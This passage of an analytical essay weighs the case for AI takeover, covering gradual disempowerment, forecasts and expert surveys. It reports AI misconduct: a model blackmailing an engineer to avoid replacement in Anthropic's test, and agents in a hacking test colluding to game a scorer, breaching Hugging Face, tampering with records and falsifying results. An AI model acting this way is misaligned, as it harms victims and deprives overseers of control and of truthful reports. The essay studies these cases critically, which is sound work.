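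The number of developers makes the problem harder, as Dung argued. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that attackers can do harm without the slow reorganisation that businesses need. They conclude that governments should strengthen likely targets, such as hospitals, schools and power grids, because restricting the technology can buy only a little time. They report that the American government has so far done little to strengthen these targets. Their claim that people can keep control is much more convincing than the claim that people will, and in the earlier guide they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

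### Losing influence without a takeover

All these safeguards depend on somebody wanting to keep AI systems within limits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no system tried to seize it. States and firms serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, office work and military service has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. A firm needs workers who will accept its wages and customers who can pay its prices.

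If AI does most of the work, those reasons weaken. A government could draw its revenue from a few AI companies and use machines to keep order. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring the result. Changes in one field would also speed up changes in another. Firms that employed hardly anyone could spend their profits on lobbying and persuasive media. The resulting laws and attitudes would make it easier to replace more people. A firm or country that held back would risk falling behind its rivals.

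This route could occur even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, so it does not depend on instrumental convergence or a deceptive machine. The purchasing controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would not prevent it, because the people in charge would approve every step. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about concentrated power and the decline of democracy than about rogue machines, but they think such political harms are unlikely to be existential.

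People can have political influence even when the economy doesn't need their work. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments court their votes and protect their pensions. Perhaps people could live on the output of machines in the same way. But pensioners live in states that still need younger people's work, and they built up their rights when those states needed their work too. No country has yet tested whether such rights would last if hardly anyone's work mattered.

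Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat society as passive. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the decline. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

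Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, and China, with its tight political control, to follow different paths from the United States. That counts against a single worldwide slide into dependence. He also suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology exists. This might halt AI development and so prevent the event people feared.

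The historical examples both support and weaken the argument, since the machine-breakers failed to stop the machines. Jedlička grants that their direct effect was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

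That delay could be decisive, because most of the methods in his examples work when their targets depend on the people using them. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. A revolt often succeeds when soldiers refuse to fire, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that by then a security force equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. If so, protest is most likely to work early, while the losses are still small and many people see no reason to protest. But few economies are anywhere near that stage, and AI is spreading slowly through ordinary workplaces, so people in most countries have more than a few years in which strikes, votes and lawsuits can still have an effect.

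## What AI agents have done without permission, and how people responded

Until 2026, most evidence about whether trained agents follow their instructions came from experiments in which researchers set up invented situations that encouraged a model to misbehave. That year, agents broke into the systems of real organisations. The break-ins are relevant to the fifth step of the claim as well as the fourth, because people had to notice what the agents were doing and decide whether to stop them.

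### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new one, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic as writing that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

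Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models as well as its own. In some versions of the test, the model faced replacement, and in others it had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to reach their goals or to keep operating.

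*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares such work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which looked like proof that she could make up phrases. Excitement about this research ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

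Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims. Much of this research relies on anecdotes. In one well-known example, GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

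Many of the scenarios also lead the model towards the bad act. In the blackmail study, the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do the same in a less contrived situation. A menacing story can also make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may waver between the two, but it might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then said another was better.

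They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which suggest a mind with settled beliefs and desires. A model can play many roles, and like an actor playing a gangster, it may behave differently outside the role.

A researcher who worked on the blackmail study accepted much of the criticism, including that control conditions are needed to measure how often a model misbehaves. But the researcher said the study was meant to search for any failure at all. One counterexample, even in an artificial situation, would refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, the researcher argued, and Anthropic had openly presented the situation as artificial. The researcher also defended the study's language, arguing that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe that character's aims, especially when the character is the helpful assistant that users usually meet.

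I find no real conflict between these positions on the main point, since finding a failure and estimating its frequency take different experiments.

A failure too rare to show up in ordinary testing can still matter when agents are run in large numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misuses its access in one run out of 100,000. Researchers who watched 1,000 ordinary runs would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, but a company that ran a million agents a day would have about ten cases daily. A staged test can show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

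### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking abilities. It had deliberately switched off their usual refusals to do such work (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, 2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation.

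About 1,200 of the models found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, in which they gained administrator access and took data. The models also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They traced it to faulty tests. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. Within about four hours, the agents had a method that worked for every task. But they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got their answers, so they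 spent days trying to get around a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

This fits Katja Grace's point that a system has more reason to break the rules when it can achieve little by following them. An agent given an impossible task scores nothing if it stays within its instructions, so even a small chance of cheating successfully raises its expected score.

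The agents were also organised. One of them gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it lay outside their task. But at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

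The rate of misbehaviour depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were less than 4 percent of all the agents in the test, but 58 percent of those that had joined the conversation and nearly all of those active in it at the height of the attack. The lowest figure includes thousands of agents that never had the opportunity to take part. The higher figures exaggerate how common the misbehaviour was, because the agents read one another's messages and most were copies of the same model. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". The incident is therefore better treated as evidence about one unusual model than as 700 separate cases.

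METR based its conclusion about motive partly on the agents' written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model reached its decision. In one study they discuss, models that had used a hint mentioned it only 20 to 30 percent of the time. In this case, though, the agents' actions also support METR's conclusion. Before the attack, most of their messages were about ways to fool the scorer.

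The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, it took out nothing important to the conclusions. One LessWrong reader wanted investigators of AI incidents to have the access and editorial independence that American transport investigators have after a crash.

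### Breaches at other organisations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations, according to the Anadolu Agency. All the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, some of them months earlier. The breaches are evidence that capable agents can do harm when a company mistakes a live system for a safe test. They are weaker evidence of defiance, because an agent told to hack a test target may not recognise that the target is real.

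Some of OpenAI's later incidents are harder to explain this way. In September the company said that agents searching American government websites over the summer had gone beyond what people asked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then, without instructions, posted it elsewhere on the internet. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files, though investigators found no patient records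 among them.

These cases caused little damage. They are relevant because gathering information is an ordinary job for an agent, whereas the Hugging Face attack grew out of a hacking test with the safeguards off.

### Runaway goals or poor security

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. In this view, agents have begun to pursue goals in ways that people did not intend or control, and more capable agents will do so with worse results. The agents recognised the limits of their task and ignored them, gained access that helped them, and tampered with records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified results, although all those METR saw were small.

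The other reading is that the incidents were security failures. Techniques de l'Ingénieur argues that an AI agent doesn't want anything but only optimises, and will go through a company's network if that is the shortest way to its objective. On this reading, the remedy is ordinary computer security. Greenblatt's summary offers some support, since the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They usually joined the attack to understand the scorer, find solutions, or obtain shared infrastructure and credentials. None of these aims clearly required power lasting beyond the test.

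But although poor security explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they then attacked anyone. The argument from instrumental convergence also doesn't require an agent to want anything in the human sense. It already applies to a system that optimises for an objective and takes whatever access helps. The main question is whether such a system would seek and keep power on a larger scale if that helped it meet its objective.

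If agents act without permission only to raise their scores, they should largely stop when their tasks are possible or when nobody scores them, and they should have no use for stolen access once a run is over. It would be much more alarming if they kept money, computing power or copies of themselves that served no current task, hid these from people, or resisted being shut down. METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents would be less worrying if developers could trace the behaviour to a few faulty training runs and remove it than if it came back in each new model.

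On present evidence, the Hugging Face agents were misaligned, because they tried to get a score by cheating, which their developers did not want. There is no good evidence that they sought lasting power. But the record is incomplete. Greenblatt notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, which was outside the investigation's scope.

### Pauses, a shelved model and an accord

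After the attack, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it again. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

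Despite these measures, an OpenAI agent got around its restrictions again in September, and the company paused training of its most capable models for a second time. Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that it lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, while Condon dates the decision to pause to 25 September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that training had "only recently" resumed.

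OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI therefore did not treat the problem as purely one of security, since the fault it named was in the model's behaviour rather than in the barriers around it. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

When training resumed, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet and gave them a large collection of stored web pages. Anthropic doubts that stored pages can faithfully reproduce complex web research, and considers isolating the training systems difficult and expensive. Training offline also can't protect anyone from a finished agent that needs the internet for its job, so developers have to change what the agent does when it meets an obstacle.

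The heads of both companies have called for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Instead, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as a commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could catch dangerous behaviour, but they don't limit how fast a company trains new models.

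On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Until those dates pass, the accord is evidence only of what the companies have promised.

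### Whether people would step in

The pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for an AI company to stop. OpenAI twice gave up valuable training time and withheld a model while competing fiercely with Anthropic, apparently without being legally required to. For anyone who gives the fifth step a high probability because they expect companies to ignore every warning, this is a reason to lower it somewhat.

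The record on noticing trouble is worse. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI reported anything. OpenAI didn't establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Either the company's staff didn't know, or they knew and failed to prevent the much larger incident in July. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and a system that did would be harder to catch.

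The pauses were also short. If the second lasted 11 days, the two general pauses add up to 25 days. If the time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for 25 days would delay it by about a fifth of one doubling. The value of the pauses depends on whether the safeguards introduced during them work, and the September escape is a bad sign for the first set. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

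Outside checks depend largely on the companies' permission. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff members access similar to its employees', and it compares them to bank examiners, but Mother Jones points out that they are far less independent than bank examiners. METR also disclosed that one co-author of its study of Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company during the project.

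The record modestly weakens the claim that people would fail to intervene, at least against agents that cause visible harm and don't resist. It gives little reason to expect the same against agents that conceal what they are doing. In July an outside victim detected the attack and made it public, which left OpenAI with little choice but to respond. A company would find it harder to intervene if only its own staff could see the warning, nobody outside had yet been harmed, and a rival was about to take the lead.

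## Forecasts, expert surveys and their record

Hardly anyone forecasts AI domination directly. Most published dates are for an earlier event, such as the automation of AI research.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method extends a trend until it reaches a chosen level. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did this for the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They started from uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at such a company work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

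months to wait = D × log2((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is the present uplift, U₁ is the uplift of an automated coder and D is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 months for D. With these values, the uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Nobody has measured these inputs well. METR's trial with programmers gave an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 delays the forecast date to May 2029. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

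The AI Futures Project has built a simulation in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Nobody knows the right values for its parameters, so the forecasters run it many times with different plausible values and count how often a given event happens by each date.

The remaining method is to ask people and report the median answer. People can allow for things a model leaves out, such as a war or a new law, but they may not be able to explain how they did so.

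The calculations also depend on judgement. Kokotajlo had estimated that an automated coder must be able to handle three-year tasks with 80 percent success. In April, he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

### Definitions and conditions

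In early 2026 the investment firm Sequoia Capital announced that AGI "is here, now", and a comment in Nature argued that present systems already have general intelligence. *Well, That Happened Fast* (treeofwoe, 2026) quotes both. That spring, an expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. The Nature comment's working definition is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. FRI requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

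FRI's date is also conditional. The panel's median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most of its members would agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if AGI arrives by 2100. This implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 percent, so the date by which the panel considered AGI more likely than not is later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project's condition works in the other direction. Its August dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments stopped frontier training next spring and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not be wrong. OpenAI has already paused some training twice, so readers who want an unconditional forecast have to estimate the chance of a longer stop and adjust the date.

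### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published the AI 2027 scenario with several co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, superintelligence follows by the end of that year, and in one of two endings the AI kills nearly everyone.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, and other members expected it later, according to co-author Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The team kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of progress going that fast or faster.

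The most likely year for an event can differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 percent chance of happening in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the event has a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of that year.

A detailed scenario is also less likely than the broader outcome it illustrates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goal that the AI systems adopt in the story. This doesn't make takeover unlikely, since many other goals could lead to it, but events are unlikely to follow the story's exact plot.

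At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. One large reason for the delay was that the team now expected AI to help less with research before coding was fully automated. The new model's representative dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that Kokotajlo gave his own prediction as "around 2030".

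The forecast dates then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April revision to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to new models. The August revision was small. The table gives the medians of the two forecasters whose views the project has published most fully. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder because it must also come up with the research ideas.

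| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The ranges around the medians are very wide. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

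### The revision of 10 November

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, was the biggest single reason for the November update. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on that measure. Besides expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. (The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the group moved its own timeline forward by five months. The five months are a comparison with the story; Lifland's median moved by about three years.)

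They used several methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman researcher. Assuming the recent rate of progress continues, with no further speed-up, gave a date by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gave late 2027. Extrapolating from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, the latest estimate.

These methods agree fairly well, but most rely on figures from Anthropic or its staff. If the company's index overstates recent progress, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

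The earliest date, February 2027, came from the simulation. The team kept its existing model and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent, so the new date is based on a few unusually fast runs.

Discarding the other runs treats the measurement as correct. Suppose the true chance of such an acceleration was 4 percent beforehand, that METR would report it 80 percent of the time if it had happened, and that METR would report it by mistake 10 percent of the time if it had not. After the report, the chance that it really happened is

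0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25 percent

If mistakes of this kind happen only 1 percent of the time, the answer is 77 percent. The error rates are invented, and outsiders can't estimate the real ones because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. Lifland and colleagues did not simply adopt the simulation's answer, but they published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their model had missed the acceleration.

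In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI deserves as much credit as METR gives it. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, doubling the researchers' output alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the computing power as well makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to under half. With METR's central figure of 1.9, the acceleration due to AI would be less than about 1.45, which would have surprised the forecasters much less. His argument depends on Anthropic's incentive to buy computing power, and a published record of its research computing would test it.

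Mowshowitz, who shares many of the forecasters' fears, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He also thinks people who changed their minds so much in November had ignored months of similar statements from the companies. A forecaster with a range as wide as Lifland's can reasonably revise a forecast substantially after one good measurement, but no outsider can establish how good this one was.

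### Christiano's warnings

Paul Christiano warned of an AI takeover in three lectures in Toronto and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures. His main claim was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said he had no quantitative model and no set of comparable past events from which to calculate a probability.

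He nevertheless gave several numbers, which answer different questions:

- If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to do that.
- On the current course, without a slowdown, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.
- For loss of control during the next year, he said "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them much.

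The last two come from the interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The figures are roughly consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and a careless rush would then end in takeover half the time, the risk of takeover is about 17 percent, though precautions would lower it.

People who repeat the warning tend to leave out its conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, understood Christiano to say that takeover could happen in the next 18 months, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Hinton said he would pass this on to a group of government leaders that Friday. Christiano sees a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months but places much of the risk later.

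His estimates have risen quickly. In September he put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Inc. Russia (2026). A constant 4 percent a year would give 11.5 percent over three years, so he already expected the annual risk to grow. Two months later his one-year figure was closer to 10 percent. He attributes the increase to AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science and to the METR study. In 2023 he had given a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040, figures that Patel called relatively modest in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He now says his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress.

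Mother Jones reports that the idea of an overthrown government by May 2027 is an outlier even among people who share his concern. Some of their estimates are for extinction, a narrower outcome than takeover. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, said in September that AI had more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Hinton called a 10 percent chance over that period not unreasonable.

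### Surveys with later dates

Larger groups give later dates, and most of them answered before November.

| Source | When people answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | by July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | by July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

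Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and later see their scores. The forecast dates for its two questions are four years apart, largely because the second question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics, were unusually accurate.

AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads, surveys people who have published at major AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. In October 2023 the median answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median has since moved to 2042.

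Small changes in a question's wording can shift the answers by more than those thirteen years. The 2023 survey asked other respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view, which is a reason not to treat any one of these medians as the field's opinion.

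In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey that asked about methods instead of dates. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They answered before most of the progress in reasoning models and agents. The result is also compatible with AGI arriving soon, since researchers could find a new method, perhaps with AI's help. "Current approaches" is also vague, and a respondent who took it to mean only bigger networks trained on more text might not count the training by reward that came afterwards.

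Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, has been the most prominent individual sceptic. His evidence in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, October 2025) included Apple's puzzle experiments, the disappointing launch of GPT-5, an OpenAI researcher's inflated claim about mathematics, and a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that AGI was a decade away. A month later, he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive before President Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term.

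### The record on both sides

AI researchers have predicted since the field began that machines would soon match people. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. Hinton underestimated how much radiologists do besides reading scans and how slowly hospitals change.

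Simon's failed forecast is weak evidence about 2027, since he had nothing like today's frontier models. But it shows that experts can misjudge how far away a goal is even when they understand the current technology better than anyone.

Since 2022, forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran that year, superforecasters gave, on average, a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

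People who expected rapid progress have underestimated it too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author writes that he had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that can be checked easily and without using many resources as on METR's suite. They turned out to be about twenty times as long.

Only some of the evidence Marcus gave in October 2025 has held up. The OpenAI researcher's claim was inflated, but within about a year AI systems had disproved a famous conjecture and written a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus also said Kokotajlo had come to think AGI probably won't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo has since returned to a forecast of 2027. Marcus's own prediction, about January 2029, is still unresolved.

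AI 2027's record depends on what one counts. When its authors graded its predictions for 2025, they found that events had moved at about 65 percent of the story's pace. At that pace, something due two years after publication would take about three. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the figure to 70 to 90 percent.

An article on the blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimated uplift, which matters most for self-improvement, at only 17 percent of what the story had predicted. A reply says that the leading AI companies' revenue, which was 80 percent of the predicted level when the authors graded it, has since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the models valuable, which they could do even if the models couldn't improve themselves.

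By November the project's calculation of how much AI helps research had gone from far behind the story to five months ahead of it within a year. This could reflect a sudden real change, or it could mean that nobody can yet measure AI's effect on research reliably. The uplift figures for early 2026 and METR's estimate came from different methods, so they can't be compared to show a trend.

Ramez Naam's comparison with real work is less favorable to the original scenario, in which agents handle tasks of several months by late 2026. Naam calculates that this overstates what they reliably do inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. The Redwood Research post suggests that horizons on companies' internal tasks are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly. The post's estimate is for 50 percent success and Naam's is for 80 percent, which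 may explain part of the disagreement.

AI systems have tended to reach given test scores sooner than forecasters expected, but the dates in several well-known predictions about work and society were too early. Dominating society would take far more than high test scores, so experts' poor record on benchmarks doesn't show that their later dates for changes to society are wrong by as much.

### Who answers and who benefits

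The median forecasts of AI company staff, forecasters and academics partly reflect who chooses to join each group. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join an AI company or write forecasts about it, while academics who doubt this are more likely to stay at universities, where they see less of the newest systems. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, but only about 15 percent of the researchers it invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

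Forecasters also influence one another. The November updates by the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra all drew on the same METR study. Cotra is married to Christiano, and she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her article. Because of these connections, the three warnings are much weaker evidence than three from people who worked separately.

Financial incentives are another reason for caution, but they can encourage more than one conclusion. Marcus called scenarios like AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to believe AGI is near. Sequoia, which declared that AGI had arrived, invests in AI companies. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent above their offer price on 19 November, two weeks after METR reported that its research had sped up. Nonprofits that warn of catastrophe may find donors more easily when people are frightened. Marcus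 writes for a newsletter with tens of thousands of subscribers who expect him to be sceptical.

Some of the warnings come with proposals that go against AI companies' commercial interests. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI and calls for a slowdown that would cost the company a great deal, although he speaks only for himself. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause. These positions don't make their forecast dates right, but the warnings don't look much like marketing.

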